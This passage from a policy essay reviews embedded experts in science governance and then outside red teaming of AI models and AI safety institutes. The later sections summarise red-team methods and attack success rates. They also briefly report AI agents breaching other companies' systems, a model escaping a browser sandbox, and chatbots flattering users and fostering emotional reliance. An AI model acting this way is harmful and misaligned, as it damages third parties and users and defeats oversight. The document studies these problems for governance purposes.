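Other critics think the programme was too gentle. They argue that researchers who share a budget with the science they study will end up making it acceptable to the public. Some of Watson's own remarks support their case. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him, from a 1996 commentary, as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." Andrews reported that he also said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had left the programme after a bitter dispute with Collins, not Watson.

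*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises a more specific complaint from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He thought the programme concentrated on the later social effects of genetics, did too little to steer the research itself, and could not be independent while it belonged to the genome project. The article nonetheless recommends a 5 percent share for research on deliberately cooling the climate, provided that the researchers are independent. It argues partly that the genome programme helped society accept the project's discoveries, which is what the critics dislike about it.

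In reply, defenders can point to research practices that changed. Dolan and colleagues credit the programme with better consent forms for genetic studies, rules for sharing people's genetic data, and advice on when to tell participants what their genes show. Its research also informed a federal report that became part of the evidence in a Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, a company that held patents on human genes. The court ruled against the company and overturned a practice that most of the industry had taken for granted. A programme that did nothing but ease the way for genetics would hardly have contributed to that. (Dolan and colleagues aren't neutral, since the programme funds the centre where Dolan works.)

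These examples show that the programme had some effect, but they don't rebut Kitcher's criticism. The programme improved how scientists treated the people they studied and changed who could own the results. There is much less evidence that it affected which research they did.

### Questioning scientists at the bench

Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University, tried to influence research while it was under way. He developed his method, socio-technical integration research, while he was a member of a nanoscale engineering laboratory. In April 2009 the National Science Foundation gave him and David Guston, who developed the idea of boundary organisations, $540,000 over three years to try it in 20 laboratories, according to CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*. The project grew to 30 studies in 13 countries, according to the grant database Grantome. The laboratories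 worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields.

A social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory, ideally for 12 weeks, and gets to know the work. The visitor then picks a decision a scientist is facing and works through it using a standard set of questions: what the choice is, which considerations matter, what the alternatives are, and what might follow from each. They repeat this as the work progresses.

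Suppose a student always uses a certain solvent because the previous student did. If a visiting social scientist asks her about alternatives, she may remember a less toxic one. Questions about outcomes may lead her to think for the first time about the people who handle the waste. She may also have a good reason to keep using the old solvent, in which case the social scientist learns from her.

*Sociotechnical Integration Research* divides the process into three stages. At first, social and ethical factors influence the work without anybody noticing, as habit did with the solvent. Then the scientists begin to notice these factors, and finally they deliberately take them into account. Fisher calls this "midstream modulation" because it happens after a funder has chosen what to support and before a regulator sees a product.

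The project's researchers reported practical changes, such as adjustments to experiments, safety and waste disposal, as well as changes in how scientists thought about their work. These changes were modest but inexpensive. The grant works out at about $18,000 per study, though some of the researchers may have had other funding. Changes are also far easier to make in the laboratory than after a factory has opened, so the method is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma.

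The evidence for the method is weaker than one would expect from the number of laboratories. The person who asked the questions usually also judged whether they had made a difference. According to an early CSPO annual report, each of the project's main investigators had to work in two comparable laboratories in different countries or regions. This comparison helps show whether the method works in different places, but it can't show what the scientists would have changed without a visitor, because both laboratories had one.

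Some scientists did not want to have these conversations. In Basel, one told the project's visiting anthropologist that he needed no justification for his work beyond the fun of it, and left the table. A visitor who depends on such people for access will find it much easier to ask about solvents than about whether the laboratory should be doing the research. A milder form of the complaint about the genome programme therefore applies here too, since the visitor may help to improve a project that a more independent critic would have opposed. Fisher could fairly reply that the more independent critic would not have had access to the laboratory.

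### Technologists in Congress

Embedding in the other direction brings technical people to those who write and enforce laws.

| | Who pays | How long people stay | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS fellows in Congress | Mostly scientific and engineering societies | One year | Members of Congress |
| TechCongress fellows | Donors other than companies | One year | Members of Congress |
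| Technologists at the US Federal Trade Commission | The agency | No fixed term | The commissioners |
| Technologists at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority | The agency | No fixed term | Senior officials, or an independent inquiry group |

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists and engineers to work in congressional offices since 1973, a year before the Office of Technology Assessment opened. In 2015, Travis Moore started TechCongress, which recruits people who know computing. He had wanted that kind of help himself as a congressional staff member. TechCongress says it had placed nearly 140 people by June 2026.

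A fellow joins a legislator's staff after a few weeks of training. Unlike the old Office's analysts, who had to satisfy both parties, fellows can help one side win an argument. They can also answer a question the same afternoon.

The best evidence on what the fellows do comes from *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), which draws on interviews with ten current and former fellows and seven of the senior staff who had supervised them. Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six had prepared hearings, and only two had worked on bills. Both fellows and supervisors said fellows were especially useful in private meetings with lobbyists, where they could tell whether a technical claim was nonsense. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required.

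Shorr's interviews also cast some doubt on the idea that technical knowledge is what Congress mainly lacks. One of the fellows with the most policy experience attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist". Another worried about sounding expert on subjects outside his own field, which is a danger in an office where nobody else can check. A supervisor thought fellows often failed to consider whether constituents would care about a proposal. However, a supervisor who had worked with both programmes preferred TechCongress fellows to AAAS fellows, who they felt struggled to get beyond their research specialties. This is only one person's opinion, which is too little to judge a programme more than 50 years old.

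The Ford Foundation paid for the study, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*, and Shorr wrote that he was not trying to judge performance or look for weaknesses, as an evaluation normally would. The interviews are a good guide to how fellows spend their time, but because he interviewed nobody from an office without a fellow, they can't show how much worse the offices would have done without fellows.

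The clearest claim that a fellow changed a law comes from the pandemic. In a short essay for New America, TechCongress's founder credited its fellows with getting a bill to strengthen the national stockpile of emergency medical supplies signed into law, and with writing the technology provisions in the COVID relief packages. He did not explain who did what. Congress already had strong reasons to rebuild the stockpile, so the fellows may have improved the bill or sped it up without being the reason it passed. The relief provisions are stronger evidence of influence, because somebody had to write them and the offices might otherwise have relied on a lobbyist's draft.

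Some of the people Shorr interviewed said that fellows were just starting to do their best work when their year was due to end. TechCongress hopes that offices will hire them, and by 2018 two of its early fellows had stayed on as staff, with Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes more recent fellows who did the same. Hiring seems to me a better measure of success than a supervisor's praise, because the office has to pay the fellow's salary.

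#### Outside money

Until an office hires a fellow, someone else pays that fellow, who may help the office write laws. Who pays matters if "personnel is policy", a Washington saying that Moore repeated to a House committee in TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021).

TechCongress takes no money from technology companies or other corporations. It says in a statement on a job board that no funder provides more than 20 percent of its budget or has any say in who becomes a fellow or where they work. These are good rules, and the limit on any one funder's share is the most useful because it helps the programme survive losing a donor it has displeased.

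Excluding companies does not remove every outside interest, because foundations have views too. Horizon, a separate fellowship, drew criticism in 2023 because much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and some of its fellows worked in offices that dealt with AI policy. Such a funder can have influence without instructing anyone, by supporting a programme that tends to choose people who already share its concerns. The fellows may still give excellent advice, but legislators should know who funds them.

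### Technologists in regulators

A regulator that hires its own technologists avoids the problem of outside funding and can keep people longer. But it has to manage a different conflict of interest, because many of the best candidates have worked for the companies it investigates or may want to later.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has had a chief technologist since 2011. In February 2023 it announced an Office of Technology. Stephanie Nguyen, who led it, said in PopSci's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that technology was changing too fast for the agency to find expertise case by case. The office hired software and privacy engineers, data scientists, investigative journalists, and researchers who study how people use products. They work with the agency's lawyers on investigations,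 but the commissioners vote on whether to bring a case.

One of the FTC's remedies shows why it is useful to combine legal and technical expertise. If a company trains an algorithm on data it had no right to collect and is ordered to delete only the data, it keeps the algorithm, which may be worth more. The FTC has therefore ordered several companies, including Amazon and WeightWatchers, to delete the algorithms as well. A lawyer had to establish that the company had no right to the data, and someone with technical knowledge had to recognize that the company would still benefit from the data after deleting it. The new office was not responsible for all of these orders, since the WeightWatchers order came in 2022, before the office existed.

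It is hard to tell what the office itself achieved, because the FTC's summary of its own work from 2021 to January 2025 doesn't separate the technologists' contribution from the lawyers'. The summary lists dozens of actions, such as banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition after the system allegedly led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting.

The FTC's Office of Technology still exists in 2026, but it looks less prominent. The FTC's *Bureau Directors* lists its chief technology officer as acting. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, from April 2026, mentions it as a supporting office but gives it no separate budget line, so outsiders can't see how many people it has. In testimony to the Senate, the FTC (2026) named four components that carry out the agency's work, and the Office of Technology was not one of them. The whole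 agency also shrank from 1,292 staff in 2024 to 1,225 in 2025, and Congress cut its funding by about a tenth for 2026.

In 2023 Nguyen said the office might check whether an AI product was "oozing with snake oil" (The Washington Times, 2023). The FTC has continued to bring technical cases under its new leadership. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when independent tests showed it was 53 percent accurate. The agency has not said whether its own technologists worked on the case.

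#### The Competition and Markets Authority

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and investigates unfair business practices, has published far more about how its technologists work. It opened a data unit in February 2019, with plans for about 10 people. By June 2022 the unit had almost 50, according to its founder, Stefan Hunt, in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (2022). The unit includes a small team of behavioural scientists, who study how the design of a website or app affects people's choices.

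The CMA's study of online advertising combined these skills. Data scientists analysed an experiment by Google and estimated that publishers earned about 70 percent less from an advertisement when the buyer could not use cookies, the small files that let companies follow people around the web. Behavioural scientists examined the screens on which people could limit this tracking, and found that the default settings and the way choices were presented favoured the platforms. Together, these findings show that companies had a strong reason to discourage people from refusing tracking, and a means of doing so.

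The CMA's cases on fake reviews are the best example of technologists changing enforcement. The unit collected reviews from several websites and searched them for suspicious patterns. This helped the CMA decide which companies to investigate, and the CMA opened cases on Google and Amazon. The technologists then wrote large parts of the formal requests for information, including questions about the algorithms each company used to catch fakes. In 2025 both companies formally promised the CMA that they would do more against fake reviews.

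This meets most of the conditions for influence, because the CMA made a specific decision about whom to investigate and the record shows that the staff's evidence contributed to it. It is less clear what the CMA would have done without the unit. Hunt writes that in another case, about Meta's use of advertising data, a data scientist enabled the team to follow important lines of inquiry it would otherwise have missed. Hunt founded the unit and was writing partly to encourage other agencies to copy it, so he had reason to choose flattering examples. But he concedes that an economist or lawyer could have understood all the technology in the CMA's most complicated case, and says the specialists' main contribution was to make that work faster and more thorough.

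The CMA still has a chief data, technology and insight officer, who oversees the unit and the agency's work on AI. According to CMA (2023), the technology advisers also study new developments before any case arises. This is the part of their job closest to early warning.

### Foresight or better decisions

The CMA unit's first research paper, published in January 2021, is a rare case of embedded staff recording what they foresaw. It reviewed how algorithms could harm consumers and competition, and aimed to map the problems the agency would face over the next five to ten years. At the time, competition law specialists mostly worried that pricing algorithms would learn to collude. The unit thought other harms were already more important, such as companies ranking their own products above their rivals'. Within 18 months, Hunt could list several investigations that had needed this knowledge.

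The paper raised the right questions, but it mostly reviewed other people's research, and the European Commission had already fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. The CMA also chooses many of its own cases, so if its staff say that algorithms will be important and it then investigates them, the prediction is partly self-fulfilling, like the forecasts of Collingridge's energy planners.

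A more specific prediction failed. Google had announced that it would remove third-party cookies, which track people across websites, from its Chrome browser. The CMA feared that this would strengthen Google's hold on advertising, so it opened a case in January 2021, before the cookies were due to go. Google agreed to let the agency monitor the design of the replacement. Hunt wrote in 2022 that Google "will be making these changes globally", but in April 2025 Google said that it would keep the cookies. The intervention may still have been right, since Google could have gone ahead on worse terms without oversight. It may even have contributed to Google's decision to keep the cookies, but that would be hard to prove.

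The genome programme published its warnings, so people can check them decades later. The other programmes left few predictions to check. Fisher's visitors asked questions rather than making predictions. Congressional fellows may well have foreseen a great deal, but they shared it in private memos and conversations. The present evidence suggests that embedded staff have mainly helped other people make better decisions, but most of it comes from the staff themselves, their supervisors, or the people who set up the programmes.

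Agencies could keep better records of what technologists contribute. Before a technologist joins a case, the team could write down what it believes and plans to do, and then note what changed and why. The technologist could add a few dated predictions, such as whether a company's proposed fix will work. Much of this material would be confidential at first, but the agency could publish its notes once the case had closed. When more congressional offices want fellows than a fellowship programme can supply, the programme could choose among equally suitable offices by lot and, a year later, compare the work of offices with and without a fellow.

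## Testing AI models with outside domain experts

Congressional fellows and laboratory visitors left few predictions to check. Outside testers of AI models leave more, because companies ask them to write down what they tried, how the model responded and how serious the problem was. This work is known as red teaming, and many of the testers are domain experts, meaning specialists in a field where people use or misuse the technology. For example, a chemist can tell whether a recipe would work, and a lawyer whether a cited case exists.

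### From choosing fields to deciding on release

OpenAI has used outside red teams since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

Company staff first choose the fields to test, because they have seen the early test results and know where they expect the model to improve. For each field, they write questions about who might be harmed, how, and by whom. The outside experts can then add to or change the list. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity, and whether the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias.

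OpenAI began looking for GPT-4 testers in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and recruited more than 50. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), their 13 main fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and economics, so the group had both technical and social expertise. But OpenAI admitted that most were highly educated or had worked in industry, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought its choices probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Such a bias seriously limits foresight, since people tend to look for the problems they know.

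OpenAI recruited more widely for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists more than 100 testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it ran.)

The company must also decide which version of the model to show them. An early version without safeguards reveals what the model could do at its worst, but it may be hard to use, and the findings may be out of date by release. The rawest version of GPT-4 was so hard to use that the experts struggled to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. A late version is closer to what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix problems. For GPT-4o, OpenAI spread the testing over four months. Ten people tested an early version, 30 tested one with some safeguards, and 65 took part in each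 of the last two rounds, using the phone app in the final round.

Testers looking for new risks get open-ended instructions, while those checking a known risk get a narrower task. Testers record the exact request and reply, the type of problem, a severity rating, and often the reason for it.

Staff then sort the findings. Some are violations of an existing rule, and others show that the company needs a new one. The most useful step is turning a finding into a test the company can rerun. DALL-E 3's testers found gaps in its handling of misleading images and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI took their requests as examples, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used an automated checker to see whether the system now handled them properly. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI built a detector that stops the conversation when this happens. In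 the company's own tests, the detector caught every meaningful case, though it also cut off some innocent conversations, particularly in languages other than English.

The outside experts do not decide whether to release the model. OpenAI considers their findings along with its automated tests and, for GPT-4o, assessments by two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that red teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning that someone outside the company should set how much risk is too much. Without such limits, an expert's finding is only advice, as was the vote of OpenAI's well-being council against adult mode.

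### Testing a much stronger model

By 2026 OpenAI was relying more on old findings and automated attacks. It tested its model GPT-6 Astra internally and externally, checked that attacks from earlier rounds no longer worked, and ran new rounds of automated attacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests from human red teams and from real use. Astra responded more safely and refused fewer harmless requests.

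Reusing old findings takes little effort and stops a company from repeating its mistakes. It reveals less about new kinds of failure, and a model that does better than the previous one may still not be safe enough to release.

That question was more pressing for Astra because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The evaluation included expert-led testing and standard benchmarks. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a browser's protective barrier.

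In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues predicted that as models improved, people would need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer was. They also warned that testing costs a lot, that reading disturbing material can harm testers, and that a leaked finding can help attackers. They did not list the risk that a model under test could attack someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

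### Public and multilingual exercises

A company can also let hundreds or thousands of people try to make a model fail. Public exercises have varied widely in size and in what counted as a result.

| Exercise | Testers | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 people | 8 | More than 17,000 conversations |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 people | 1 | 200 reports of flaws |
| Singapore, 2024, in person | 54 experts | 4 | 1,335 confirmed cases of bias |
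| Singapore, 2024, online | 308 people | 4 | 1,887 confirmed cases of bias |
| Gray Swan and the UK's AI safety institute, 2025 | Open to the public | 22 | 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
| Singapore, 2026 | More than 80 experts | 2 | Success rates for four types of attack |

In 2023, participants at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* describes the event, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary. The organisers found that the most successful ways to make the models fail were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. When people tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions, it may give them the answer they want instead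 of a correct one. OpenAI had already noted this tendency in GPT-4, but the participants showed how easily it could arise without bad intent.

The organisers could not easily compare the eight models, because some had extra layers of protection and others had little safety training. The 2024 event avoided this problem by testing a single model against its own documentation. Participants had to report behaviour that the model's designers had not intended, and the organisers paid $7,400 in rewards, according to *To Err is AI* (2024).

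Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, offered $171,800 in prizes and attracted far more attempts. Only about 3.4 percent succeeded, but this low rate is not reassuring, because a determined attacker loses almost nothing from a failed attempt and can keep trying.

#### Singapore's exercises

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tested AI models with both experts and a larger crowd. It invited linguists, sociologists and other specialists from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in the models' answers. Before testing began, each country's experts named the three kinds of bias that mattered most there. The Indian group added caste to the standard categories, and the South Koreans added physical appearance.

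Thai participants pointed out that "temple kids" is a term for poor children, which a developer in California would probably not know. This is a good example of bridging, because finding the fault required both access to the model and knowledge of the society where people would use it.

The experts posed as ordinary users rather than attackers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) states that 86 percent of their successful attempts took only one request. Flattering questions also worked well. A model that might not readily name a country's poorest city would often name its richest.

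Trained reviewers confirmed about 60 percent of the cases that the experts submitted, and nearly the same share of those from a later online round. Each expert produced about 25 confirmed cases in half a day, compared with six for each online participant over 12 days, though some online participants may have logged in only briefly. Some cases were hard to judge. When a man from Bihar asked where to find a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and a tester reported the answer as biased. IMDA thought it might just be sensible advice, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

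About 69 percent of the experts' successes were in regional languages, not English. This could mean that the safeguards were weaker in those languages, or that the testers spoke them better. A second exercise, in January 2026, gives somewhat stronger evidence because it also counted failed attempts. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make AI applications reveal secret information that the organisers had hidden. One type of attack succeeded 53 percent of the time in regional languages and 22 percent in English. But attacks that relied on social or cultural pressure succeeded more often in English (38 percent) than in regional languages (26 percent). IMDA (2026) concluded that developers cannot protect users in other languages by improving safeguards only in English. The testers attempted the same seven puzzles in English and a regional language, so practice may have affected the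 results.

Public exercises would be a poor way to test whether an AI model would help with biological weapons. Most participants could not judge the answers, and a correct answer would be dangerous to share. Experts working under confidentiality are better suited to this testing. Many people can, however, recognise stereotypes and misleading flattery in a model's answers.

### The warning about emotional reliance

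OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, from August 2024, warned that people might become emotionally reliant on the model. During early testing, some users had used language that suggested a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It suggested that such relationships might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human company, and that a model that remembers personal details could make people dependent on it.

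The testers supplied the evidence, and OpenAI's staff seem to have recognised its importance. OpenAI says the remarks came from "red teaming and internal user testing", so it is unclear whether an outside expert or an employee said goodbye to the model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, credits OpenAI's researchers with noticing the remarks. They were already looking for such signs, because they had asked the red team to cover emotional and humanlike behaviour, among other subjects.

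Both of the 2021 lists of language model risks had already included this concern. OpenAI deserves more credit for connecting it to particular features of its product, such as memory and a voice that answers about as fast as a person does.

#### How the warning turned out

People did become attached. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Users compared the change to losing a friend, and one insisted that a companion called Rui could not exist on any other model. These were some of the most attached users, so their posts don't show how common such feelings are.

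*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people in which the heaviest users reported more dependence on the chatbot. Heavy use may have made them dependent, or people already inclined to depend on it may have used it more.

The most serious claims have been made in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that GPT-4o encouraged him to depend on it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Other families have brought similar cases. These lawsuits allege harm from reliance, but a complaint contains only the plaintiff's account, and a settlement would not establish what caused a death.

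By the rules for scoring a warning, this one was right that attachment would occur but less accurate about how serious the consequences might be. The passage on reliance does not mention suicide, which OpenAI's testers treated mainly as a question of what the model should refuse to discuss. The families allege that the two problems combined when a vulnerable person came to trust a chatbot over many conversations and then discussed suicide with it.

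The emphasis on voice may also have been too narrow. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o and models from Google, Anthropic and Mistral in longer conversations. All four often behaved in ways that build a relationship, such as validating the user's feelings. So the tendency wasn't unique to GPT-4o and didn't depend on a new voice feature.

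There is little sign that the warning changed the product at first. OpenAI built a detector after finding that GPT-4o could imitate a user's voice, but it responded to signs of attachment by promising further research, and introduced its well-being council 14 months later. This may be partly because software can spot a copied voice in a single reply, whereas reliance develops over weeks. Testers are also unlikely to become attached to a model they are trying to make fail.

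### The warning about dangerous biology

OpenAI included specialists in biological risk among its GPT-4 testers because a model might help people make weapons. The usual warning is that someone with little training might use a chatbot to learn laboratory skills that would otherwise take years with a teacher.

The best direct test is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. Nobody taught the participants the procedures. The people assessing the samples did not know which group each one came from.

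The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers had made assumptions about the success rates when planning the trial. A separate group of biology experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted the rates.

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4 percent | 18.8 percent |
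| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 27.0 percent | 12.0 percent |
| Actual result | 5.2 percent | 6.6 percent |

Both groups of forecasters misjudged how hard the work would be and how much AI would help. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group finished, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models had no safety filters during the trial, so filters cannot explain the result.

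The models may still have helped. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

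Results were very different when the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The exception was one long virology exercise, in which people without AI did about as well as those with it.

The difference suggests that novices in the laboratory needed not only to know what to do but also to handle living cells and recognise when something looked wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. The models sometimes recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner would often not have known. In red teaming, an expert may get much more from a model than the person the company is worried about, because a virologist asks better questions than a novice and can ignore bad answers.

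#### What the trial cannot show about newer models

The trial ended in August 2025, so its results reflect the models people used that summer. GPT-5 became available only on August 7, about two weeks before the end. Newer models may make fewer errors, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have already improved on some tasks that went badly. People are also getting better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

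The trial also did not test a trained biologist, a team, or somebody with automated laboratory equipment. But it was easier than a real attempt would be, because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

On present evidence, the warning is unproven for novices doing physical laboratory work and better supported for tasks on a computer. That doesn't make it a false alarm, because it gave no date and the trial could not rule out a real effect even in 2025. The predictions of a large effect in this trial were wrong, and companies should stop citing them. Repeating the trial with current models and either more participants or tasks that more people can finish would be a fair way to settle the question.

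### Effects that testing a single model misses

Some critics object to treating red teaming as a form of oversight. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, argues for more public involvement and attention to who has power over these systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes testers for concentrating on flaws in individual models and overlooking what happens when people, models and institutions interact.

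For example, a tester might reasonably rate it a minor fault if a chatbot flatters someone by agreeing too readily with their opinion about a neighbour. But if hundreds of millions of people get such answers every week, some may become surer of their opinions and less willing to hear objections, which no single conversation would reveal. Switching to another company's product might not help, since the 2025 comparison found validation in more than half of the messages from all four models.

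Defenders can reply that red teaming was never meant to do everything. Ahmad and colleagues say that no single process can capture all the effects of AI, and that companies also need other research and public views. Many social effects arise only after release, so testers can't find them beforehand. They can still notice early signs, as they did with emotional reliance, and researchers can follow these up with surveys and trials.

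More public participation would only partly answer the critics. Singapore's exercise shows that a wider group brings knowledge a company lacks. But the crowd at DEF CON had two and a half days, which, like the time experts get, is too short to see how a person changes over a year. Studying slow effects requires time and data about use, whoever does the testing.

The defence is weaker if the follow-up has no consequences. After OpenAI warned about reliance, millions of people kept using GPT-4o while researchers studied the problem. A company could decide before release what it will measure, for how long, and what result would make it change the product. An outside body could set those conditions, which would partly provide the external thresholds that Ahmad and colleagues wanted.

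Critics and companies agree on the value of acting early. The MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI* highlights the critics' finding that red teaming works better while developers are still shaping a system. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, advises people in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* to ask how a company uses its findings and not to reward the company that reports the fewest failures. This advice is sensible because the easiest way for a company to lower its count is to test less thoroughly.

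## AI safety institutes and the expertise they have

OpenAI researchers have argued that someone outside the company should set the limits on acceptable risk. A government AI safety institute is an obvious candidate, because it can test a model without profiting from its release. But most of these institutes can't stop a release, or even require a developer to show them a model beforehand.

| Body | Main job | Funding reported in 2024 | Power over release |
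|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | Tests advanced models and studies some of their social effects | £100 million until 2030 | None |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, US | Tests models and develops voluntary standards | $10 million for 2024–25 | None |
| AI Office, EU | Enforces the law on general-purpose models | €46.5 million to set up | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| AI Safety Institute, Japan | Tests models and develops standards | No clear figure | None |
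| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | Research | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | None |

The funding figures come from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The paper groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced models and have no regulatory powers. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024.

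### The American, European and Asian bodies

The American center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, and had about a dozen staff in 2024. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and it often works with the British institute. The two tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

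In August 2026 the White House finalized voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American AI models can hack. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) notes that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI had breached other companies' systems. The official cited in the article did not explain what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported. A month later the government still had not released the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials may have good reason to keep the individual tests secret, since a published test is easier to cheat on, but without the framework outsiders can't tell what counts as a bad result or what would follow from one.

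Unlike the other AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, fine companies, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. In 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists.

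A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The Act calls for these experts to have scientific or technical expertise in AI. It permits social expertise on the panel but does not require it, as was also the case for the advisory council of the old Office of Technology Assessment. The panel may include some social expertise anyway because of the risks involved. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models lists four that companies should always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which an engineer alone would struggle to judge.

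Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing research centre. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had really become an institute like the British one. But Singapore's government has been unusually good at finding social expertise. The media authority that announced the centre's new role also ran the exercises in which linguists and sociologists looked for stereotypes in AI models.

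### The changes of 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (still AISI). It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The international network of these institutes has since dropped "safety" too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

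Britain's AISI has continued to study AI's social effects since it was renamed. It has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, why they flatter users, and whether they disclose that they are AI when asked. It has also run a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of its blog posts between the renaming and late October 2026 was mainly about bias or discrimination. The government therefore seems to have removed that subject from AISI's work and kept the other social subjects.

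The United States went further in cutting social questions from its institute's work, but it didn't remove them all either. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the institute's research partners had dropped references to fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". That September the renamed center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly to see how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. It is reasonable for a security body to study foreign propaganda, but measuring it takes much the same skills as measuring bias against a minority, so the choice between them was political and had little to do with the center's expertise.

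### The British institute

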